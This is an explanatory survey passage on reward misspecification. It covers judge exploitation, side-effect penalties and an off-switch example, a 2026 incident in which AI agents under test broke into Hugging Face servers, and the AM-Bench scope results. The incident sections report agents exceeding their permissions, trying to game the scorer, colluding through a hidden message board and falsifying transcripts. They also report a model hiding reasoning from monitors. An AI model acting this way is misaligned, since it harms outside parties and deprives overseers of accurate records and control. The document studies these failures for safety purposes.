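Huang and colleagues' two-stage system follows the first rule. With the original judge, it raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3% and added 25.7% to the training time. The gain came from recovering correct answers that the rule checker had rejected. But the judge is the part of the system that a policy can exploit, so Huang and colleagues recommend one that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. A judge of this kind showed no sign of being exploited in training and recognised 78% of the correct answers that the rule checker had missed. At that rate,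 adding it to a checker that wrongly rejects 14% of correct answers would reduce the share rejected to about 3%.

Fine-tuning judges on phrases they had wrongly accepted can also help. In experiments by Li, Wu and Liu, it prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search still found phrases that the fine-tuned judges accepted in 9% to 31% of cases.

*Auditing samples* before training shows where the tests need work. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and calculated the share of those passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. Repairing the tests of the 18 worst exercises would remove about half of the false positives. An audit rejects nothing by itself, but mistakes in the extra tests can make a sound exercise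 look faulty. An audit can also miss errors when few programs pass. If only four sampled programs pass and none is a false positive, the true share of false positives could still be as high as 60%.

Occasional use of a perfect checker can help when it is impractical to run at every step. In the arithmetic experiments, using it once every ten steps was enough for performance to improve after a delay instead of plateauing, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. The model usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

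*Stopping early* avoids false rejections but gives up whatever the model might still have learned. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four orders for the training problems. In real training with these orders, exploitation became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. Just before that point, the share of samples that solved the problem without exploitation was 4.7% higher in relative terms, so the delay left more time for useful learning. A designer still needs a way to recognise when exploitation begins. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, it would have looked like a sudden improvement to anyone watching only the training reward.

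## Side effects that a goal state does not rule out

A checker that never makes a mistake can still reward a robot that broke something while reaching the goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can penalize that, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and listing every such disruption in advance may not be feasible.

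*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler example. Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to say that it shouldn't break a vase on the way.

### What the detour costs

Suppose the direct route takes four steps and runs through the vase, while the route around it takes six. The reward is 1 at the door and γ = 0.9.

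through the vase: 0.9⁴ = 0.656

around the vase: 0.9⁶ = 0.531

Alice specified only the door, but the discount makes the direct route worth 0.125 more. The robot therefore breaks the vase unless a penalty for breaking it lowers the return by more than 0.125. If the vase breaks at the second step, the penalty is discounted to 0.81 of its size, so the designer has to set it above 0.154.

Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) stress in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that this robot can predict that its plan will break the vase. It lacks only a reason to avoid that. Side effects can also come from gaps in what a robot can predict. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) trace them in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* to models that ignore parts of the environment, and they consider such omissions inevitable in complex settings. If the robot's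 model doesn't include vases, a penalty for broken vases won't change its route.

### Adding the vase to the goal

Alice could instead specify a goal state in which the robot is at the door and the vase is intact. The direct route then earns 0 and the detour earns 0.531, so the robot takes the detour and doesn't break the vase.

The fuller goal still allows harm that the robot undoes before the end. For example, the robot could block the only exit while someone needed to leave, then move aside and continue to the door. The goal also allows harm that it doesn't cover, such as a broken vase in the next room.

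Risk is a less obvious problem. Suppose the robot can squeeze past the vase in four steps, and the vase survives 85% of the time. The expected return is 0.85 × 0.656 = 0.558, which is higher than the detour's 0.531. The robot will accept any risk of breakage below 19%, because a broken vase counts only as a failed attempt. Whenever the vase survives, the final state is the same as after the detour.

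A goal that specifies more of the state also penalises changes that nobody minds, such as a moved newspaper when the goal photograph includes one. Shah and colleagues tested a reward that penalised every difference from the room's initial features. In a room with a toy train running around a track, the robot immediately broke the train, because that kept the train's location the same.

### Inferring preferences from the room

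Shah and colleagues observe that people have usually been acting in a room before a robot arrives. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it, and if she hadn't cared, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. The intact vase is therefore evidence that she wants it intact.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), assumes that Alice acted for T steps before the robot observed the state s₀. Her unknown reward is a weighted sum of features:

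r(s) = θ · f(s)

Here f(s) lists features such as the number of broken vases, and θ holds their weights. For any θ, the algorithm predicts how Alice would behave, using

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

This means that she nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others, and chooses almost at random when they are about equally good. The probability of the present state is then a sum over every history τ that could have led to it:

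p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

The algorithm looks for the θ that makes this probability highest, after allowing for a prior on the weights.

Suppose Alice crossed the room five times. The direct route breaks the vase, so the vase is still intact only if she took the detour every time. If she doesn't care about the vase, the direct route has a Q value of 2 and the detour 1, so she takes the detour on each crossing with probability e¹/(e¹ + e²) = 0.27. If she wants the vase intact, a penalty of 3 for breaking it makes the direct route's Q value −1. If she wants it broken, that Q value is 5.

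| Alice's preference | Intact after one crossing | Intact after five crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the vase broken | 1.8% | about 2 in a billion |
| Doesn't care | 27% | 0.14% |
| Wants the vase intact | 88% | 53% |

After Alice makes one crossing, the vase is about three times as likely to be intact if she cares about it as if she doesn't. After five crossings, it is nearly 400 times as likely. A carpet gives no such evidence of her preferences, because it looks the same whether or not she walked on it.

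The algorithm doesn't try every θ. It starts with a guess and considers the pasts that could have produced s₀, each weighted by its probability. It then raises the weight of features that are more common in those pasts than in the behaviour it would expect from Alice under the current guess, and lowers the weight of features that are less common. Finally, it adds the inferred reward to the one Alice specified:

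θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_specified

where λ sets the importance of her explicit instruction.

### Five small rooms

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of a few squares. They compared it with the penalty for any change and with relative reachability, a penalty for making states harder to reach.

| Room | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|
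| Vase on the direct route | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase |
| Vase and moving toy train | Breaks the train | Avoids both | Avoids both |
| Apple trees and a basket with two apples, no specified reward | Does nothing | Harvests no apples | Harvests apples |
| Train that needs a new battery, reward only for the door | Lets the train stop | Lets the train stop | Replaces the battery |
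| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase | Breaks the vase |

The apple and battery rooms show the advantage of inferring preferences, since both penalties discourage changes that Alice wants. But in the battery room, RLSP also inferred that Alice dislikes batteries. One battery was gone and the train was running, which fits a dislike of batteries almost as well as a wish for a running train. The apple room also raises the concern, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge, that a robot might do a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

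In the last room, Alice would not have passed the vase whether or not she cared about it, so the robot can learn almost nothing about her preferences from finding it intact. This failure depends on the robot knowing where she started. If the robot assumes she could have started anywhere, some of her possible routes pass the vase, and the algorithm takes these into account.

RLSP also needs the right value of T, the number of steps Alice is assumed to have acted before the robot arrives. With T set to 100 in the battery room, the observed state was possible only if Alice had waited until step 98 to insert the battery. No reward function fits that behavior well, and performance fell. Shah and colleagues also worry that a robot may see only part of a plan. For example, a robot that arrives while Alice is repainting might infer that she likes dust sheets on the sofa.

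The method also requires hand-written features and an accurate model of how the room changes on its own. Without that model, a robot might infer that Alice put the dust on the shelf. Some preferences are satisfied without human effort. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they want to keep it.

### Relative reachability

The alternative is to penalise side effects without finding out what anyone wants. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at each step:

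r(s, a) − β × d(s; s′)

where d measures how far the current state s deviates from a *baseline* state s′, such as the state that would exist if the robot had done nothing.

A simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But once the robot has done anything irreversible, this measure is already at its maximum of 1, so a robot that has broken one vase can break the rest without further penalty. Relative reachability instead measures how many possibilities the robot has closed off:

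d = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from state s. It is 1 if the robot is already at x and shrinks by a discount factor for each step needed to get there. In the undiscounted version, it is 1 for any state the robot can certainly reach and 0 for any it can't reach.

If a room has two vases, each either intact or broken, and five places where the robot can stand, there are 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 states. With both vases intact, the robot can reach all 20. Breaking one leaves 10, for an undiscounted penalty of 10/20 = 0.5, and breaking both leaves 5, for a penalty of 0.75. With a hundred vases, breaking one still gives a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all of them gives almost 1. This is a weakness, because breaking the hundredth vase adds practically nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states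 that people value most, and learning these weights from human feedback.

One test of relative reachability used a box-pushing puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small safety tests. The robot has to move a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. On a scale where 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the score for taking the unsafe route, a robot using a simpler measure scored 0, and one using relative reachability scored close to 1.

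### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in the robot's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the return that the robot could obtain if it took action a and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

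penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the robot's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, with values of 4, 5 and 1 if the robot does nothing and 2, 5 and 2 if it breaks the vase. The penalty is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 and the divisor is 10. With λ = 0.67, breaking the vase reduces the robot's reward by 0.20. This exceeds the 0.154 needed in the example with the door, so the robot would take the detour as long as the extra steps reduce its reward only slightly.

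The random rewards contain no information about vases. The method works if most goals depend on some of the same things, so that an action that interferes with the unknown correct goal also interferes with many random ones. In the box puzzle, five random rewards were enough.

Turner and colleagues ran five gridworld tests, each with one thing the robot should not do: push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt where it will break, or block a pallet that is already moving toward a person.

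| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility preservation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, penalising only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The same, without looking ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

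The fourth row shows why the penalty uses absolute values. A robot that avoids being switched off gains the ability to pursue nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also makes it harder for the robot to bring about improvements that people want.

The bottom row fails because the effect of disabling the switch comes later. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the robot stays on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the robot can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1, although nearly all of the 250 depends on whether the switch is disabled. To correct this, the full method simulates several steps of inaction after each choice, which requires a model of the environment.

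Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with the same design choices. The comparison therefore mostly supports those choices, and is weaker evidence that attainable utility is the better measure.

The size of the penalty is also hard to set. When λ is above 1, the robot never reaches the goal, because reaching it ends the attempt and every auxiliary value falls to zero. When λ is too small, the side effects return. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the robot does something useful. Krakovna and colleagues chose β by checking each value against a hidden score that included the side effect, which nobody would have in a real kitchen.

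### The baseline problem

Both penalties measure the robot's effects against a baseline, and the obvious baselines all fail in some cases. Using the starting state makes the robot resist changes that other people cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a belt toward a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state can no longer be restored. With this baseline, both penalties led the robot to take the dish off the belt, although this didn't help it reach its goal.

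A second baseline is the state that would exist if the robot had never acted. This solves the problem in the restaurant example but fails in the rescued vase example. Without the robot, the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The robot therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt to remove the deviation.

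Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step. The robot is penalized once for moving the vase and has no incentive to undo the rescue. Krakovna and colleagues found in their experiments that this *stepwise* baseline worked in the restaurant, on the belt and in the box puzzle, with both relative reachability and attainable utility.

But doing nothing isn't always harmless. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, which it would drop if it suddenly stopped. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Measured against a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a deviation, so the penalty ignores it. They suggest a baseline such as "keep following the road", but acknowledge that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to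 the task. Amodei and colleagues similarly propose starting from a policy known to be safe, but someone has to supply that policy first.

Shah and colleagues argue that inaction seems like a good baseline only because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so most changes make it worse. Inferring what people want would also allow changes that improve it. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that, with a penalty on impact alone, a robot asked for coffee might buy a cup instead of making one, to avoid affecting the water and the coffee machine.

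Krakovna and colleagues object that RLSP itself uses the starting state as its baseline, and they expect RLSP to interfere when the environment is changing. The toy train is some evidence against this, because RLSP gave no weight to the train's position and left it running. But the train follows a fixed track and the robot's model predicts its motion perfectly, which makes it a much easier case than a restaurant full of people.

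### Goals with constraints

A designer can also forbid certain actions and let the robot maximise its reward within those limits. A constraint applies at every step, so it can protect things that the final state doesn't show. For example, a rule that the robot must stay a metre away from people excludes a dangerous shortcut even if nobody gets hurt. A large enough task reward will outweigh any fixed penalty, but a constraint holds however large the reward for breaking it.

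This rigidity makes constraints unsuitable as a general defence against side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to make an omelette but can't break an egg because it must never make the starting state unreachable. A penalty can allow the robot to break the egg but not the vase, because the robot gains more from breaking the egg. Suppose breaking either one has a deviation of 0.5, making the omelette earns 1, and taking the route through the vase gains 0.125. Ignoring discounting of the penalty, any β between 0.25 and 2 allows the omelette and protects the vase.

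Turner and colleagues doubt that designers can specify all the relevant constraints. In a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, the designer lists the features that the robot may change, and the robot asks a supervisor before changing any others.

Constraints can also come from a supervisor's corrections. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) analyses a robot that doesn't know the true reward and learns only from a supervisor's interventions. The behaviours that minimise interventions define a problem with a limited set of states and actions. The robot can't stay within these limits just by avoiding every action that triggers an intervention, presumably because a harmless-looking step can lead to a place where an intervention is unavoidable. Training that also favours random behaviour, a common technique, is equivalent to maximising randomness within the limits with a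 reward of zero. The interventions don't give the robot a goal within those limits, so a goal such as reaching the door would still have to come from the user.

### Larger environments

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is practical only in very small worlds. RLSP has a similar problem because it sums over every possible past. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced Deep RLSP, which replaces this sum with neural networks that simulate backwards from the observed state. Deep RLSP then simulates forwards from the simulated past and adjusts the reward until the two simulations match. It learns its features with an autoencoder.

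They tested it on simulated robots that move continuously. In each test, the system received one or more states from a policy that already performed the task. The table shows returns for tests with a single state, averaged over three training runs. For comparison, the last column gives results for a simpler method that rewards the robot for keeping its features similar to those of the observed state, much as if that state were the goal.

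| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Observed state as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Run forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Run backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Hop forward | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

The simpler method did better on three of the four tasks. The states include joint speeds, so one snapshot of a running body shows its direction and speed. The pendulum result is also less impressive than it looks, because its standard error of 299 is about as large as the average, which suggests that one run succeeded and two failed. Deep RLSP had a clearer advantage when the system had to learn to balance on one front leg from a single state. Its policy balanced and moved forward, though it sometimes fell over, while the simpler method's policy looked nothing like the original.

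None of these larger tests measured side effects. Lindner and colleagues did repeat the 2019 gridworld tests with the original hand-written features, and Deep RLSP recovered the desired behaviour in every room that the exact algorithm could solve. Learned features would not have worked there, because nothing marks the squares with the doors as important. Lindner and colleagues also note that the method assumes one person shaped the room, whereas in realistic settings many people do.

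Work on attainable utility preservation has turned to the choice of λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary Q values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, instead of fixing it beforehand. Its statistical method is related to the conformal prediction that some robots use to decide when to ask a question. The method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but an occasional vase may still break. The system also needs a signal that an undesirable outcome has occurred, so it would not become more cautious if a vase broke without anyone noticing.

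## Agents scored on results that went outside their permissions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. An agent here is a language model that works by using software tools, sometimes for days.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, both from August 2026. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account.

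### The task and the score

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a *flag*, a piece of data that the target system protects. Under the instructions, it could use only one specified flaw and would fail if it got the flag any other way.

The instructions therefore told agents to obtain a flag and limited how they could do it, but METR found that the scoring in OpenAI's version of the benchmark never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents, however, had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a second model to read their transcripts and disqualify flags obtained in the wrong way.

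OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

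### Answers or the scorer

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. OpenAI's technical report also describes a search for solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer.

One reason is that the agents already had the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the full investigation, writes that within four hours they developed a cheat that gave them the flag for any task. They still lacked a way to make the flag look properly earned, and they hoped to find details of how the scorer worked in Hugging Face's systems.

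The other reason is what the agents wrote in their reasoning. METR used a language model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
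| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records. METR did not check these classifications in detail. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of its analysis, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The 60% figure is therefore rough, but the argument that the agents already had the flags doesn't depend on it.

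The incident is an awkward example of the dangers of outcome-only reward because the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had. If they had known that only the flag counted, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. The evaluation also measured the agents without training them, so any effect of reward on their behaviour must have come from earlier training.

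### Did the agents know their limits?

METR found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, so the evidence is mostly against the explanation that the task named a result and left out the limits. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same limit but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

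Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to join after identifying the activity as malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them alerted anyone.

### Impossible tasks and persistence

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The evidence is most specific for the tasks. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluations, 198 have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, though ExploitGym's creators estimate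 that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

An agent that obeys the instructions is certain to fail an impossible task. A more persistent agent has more time to try forbidden methods. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. The internal model made up 95% of the participants, but this is weaker evidence that persistence matters, because neither account gives the number of copies of each model that OpenAI launched.

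### What training had rewarded

OpenAI also reviewed the internal model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a local copy of a social media site so that its "updated" time showed a particular date and hour. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program, but it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was also rewarded.

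In both cases, the reward depended on the result, whether or not the agent reached it by a forbidden route. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the model's training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant in that run, but more serious communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

This supports the view that outcome reward contributed, but does not show how much. OpenAI did not report a comparison with a model trained on the same tasks but penalised for forbidden actions. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The internal model had also been trained to collaborate with other agents through an approved tool, and OpenAI believes this habit carried over to the improvised message board.

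### Failed containment

Weak containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they tried. OpenAI had several chances to stop them. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff said stopping it was unnecessary. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. Staff rebuilt the service, and testing resumed two days later.

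The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

### AM-Bench removes the limits on purpose

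The incident had too many causes to show the effect of a task's wording. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested mathematics checkers, changed only the wording of 48 office, programming and system administration tasks.

Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The context includes details such as which file to use, and the constraints cover what the agent may open or change. The researchers tested five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and two from DeepSeek. They combined each model with four *harnesses*, the programs that manage a model's context and tools, and ran every combination three times on each version of the 48 tasks, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs.

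A program checked separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it stayed within the limits of the complete version.

| Version of the task | Completed | Overstepped the limits | Completed within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 1.3% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 5.7% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 8.3% | 27.8% |
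| Missing context | 21.0% | 8.1% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 53.4% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 95.3% | 0.0% |

Without the constraints, agents completed about as many tasks as before, but every completed run broke a limit. A user who looked only at the finished work would have seen nothing wrong.

Nobody had told these agents about the limits, so the 95.3% doesn't measure disobedience. In one example, an agent has to find times for a meeting. The complete version forbids it to open protected profiles. The version without constraints drops this rule and also invites the agent to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful". That includes the forbidden material, so an agent that opens it is doing what the request suggests.

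The ambiguous version is a fairer test. It still forbids the agent to retrieve clearly secret material, but describes the protected profile as a resource for checking the final submission. Across all the tasks, agents broke their limits in about half of these runs. If a developer had trained on these runs and rewarded only completion, 53% of the rewarded runs would have broken the limits.

Judging agents' actions can also change which system looks best. When constraints were ambiguous, the smaller DeepSeek model completed 5.0 percentage points more tasks than GLM-5.3, but 12.7 points fewer while staying within the limits.

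Agents could have asked about the missing rules but seldom did. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked a question had received the complete instructions, the share of runs within the limits would have risen only from 46.6% to 50.8% with ambiguous constraints, and from 4.7% to 9.4% with missing ones. Missing goals prompted far more useful questions. An agent without a goal may be unable to continue, whereas one without constraints can finish the job and never notice that anything is missing.

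### Other tests of staying in scope

Huang and colleagues describe a related benchmark, UnderSpecBench (2026), which makes instructions for managing software systems less clear and counts actions on the wrong target or outside the permitted scope. Another, LHAW (2026), removes information from long tasks and gives the agent a tool for asking the user questions.

Cyberattack tests more closely resemble the July incident. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during such tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The models can't be ranked from these counts without knowing how many attempts each made at the tests, but the counts show that the problem isn't confined to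 one company.

OpenAI reports in its system card that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's evaluations include a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The publication Transformer cautions that Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, so the good results may partly reflect behaviour that the model shows only in tests.

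### Are clear instructions enough?

AM-Bench provides the best evidence that they are, since agents with complete instructions stayed within the limits in 98.7% of runs. OpenAI got a similar result from a test it created after the incident to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and its standing instructions, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. Because the harness changed at the same time, the instructions may not account for the whole drop.

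The agents in AM-Bench also had little reason to disobey. In the complete meeting task, agents are told that the forbidden profile isn't needed, and they can finish the work without opening it. On an impossible ExploitGym task, an agent had to either stay within the limit or go after the flag, and in July hundreds of agents went after the flag. AM-Bench doesn't test that choice.

Even a low rate can be too high when many agents are running. The 1.3% in AM-Bench is about 37 of 2,880 runs. If 30% of agents would attack outside systems under weak instructions, and better instructions cut this to 0.3%, 60 out of 20,000 agents would still attack. In July, a single agent set up the main message board, and hundreds of others then used it.

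### Enforcing limits and scoring actions

Written limits work better when the system also enforces them. OpenAI is removing internet access, including indirect routes, from its riskiest tests and adding independent barriers. Enforced limits hold whether or not an agent agrees with them, unless it finds a way around them, as the July agents did.

Another option is to score the actions as well as the result. AM-Bench does this by multiplying two marks, each 0 or 1:

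success = completion × compliance

An agent that finishes the task by exceeding its permissions gets 0. But on an impossible task, an agent that stops and reports the problem also gets 0, so a developer who trained on this score would have to add a reward for stopping. OpenAI plans to use reward models throughout training to discourage unsafe behaviour. These models score actions that someone has identified as unacceptable, whereas the penalties for side effects cover any large change. A policy may learn to exploit the reward models, as it does answer checkers.

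An agent may also falsify the record of its actions, which makes any score based on that record less reliable. The July agents worked on ways to alter their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied, though all were small tests. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that METR received.

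### Monitoring and pauses

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts now go to staff at any hour, and if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it made that estimate in hindsight, and the July agents were easier to catch because they wrote openly about their plans. According to Transformer's account of the system card, Astra is much harder to monitor and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

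A company can also stop the work or withhold the model. OpenAI stopped training and running the internal research model on July 25. It also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident and held back a larger run until August 28, when new safety requirements were in place.

Withholding a model from release protects the public from its use in products, but the company still has to run the model to test it. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the July attack, so deciding not to release it would not have protected Hugging Face.
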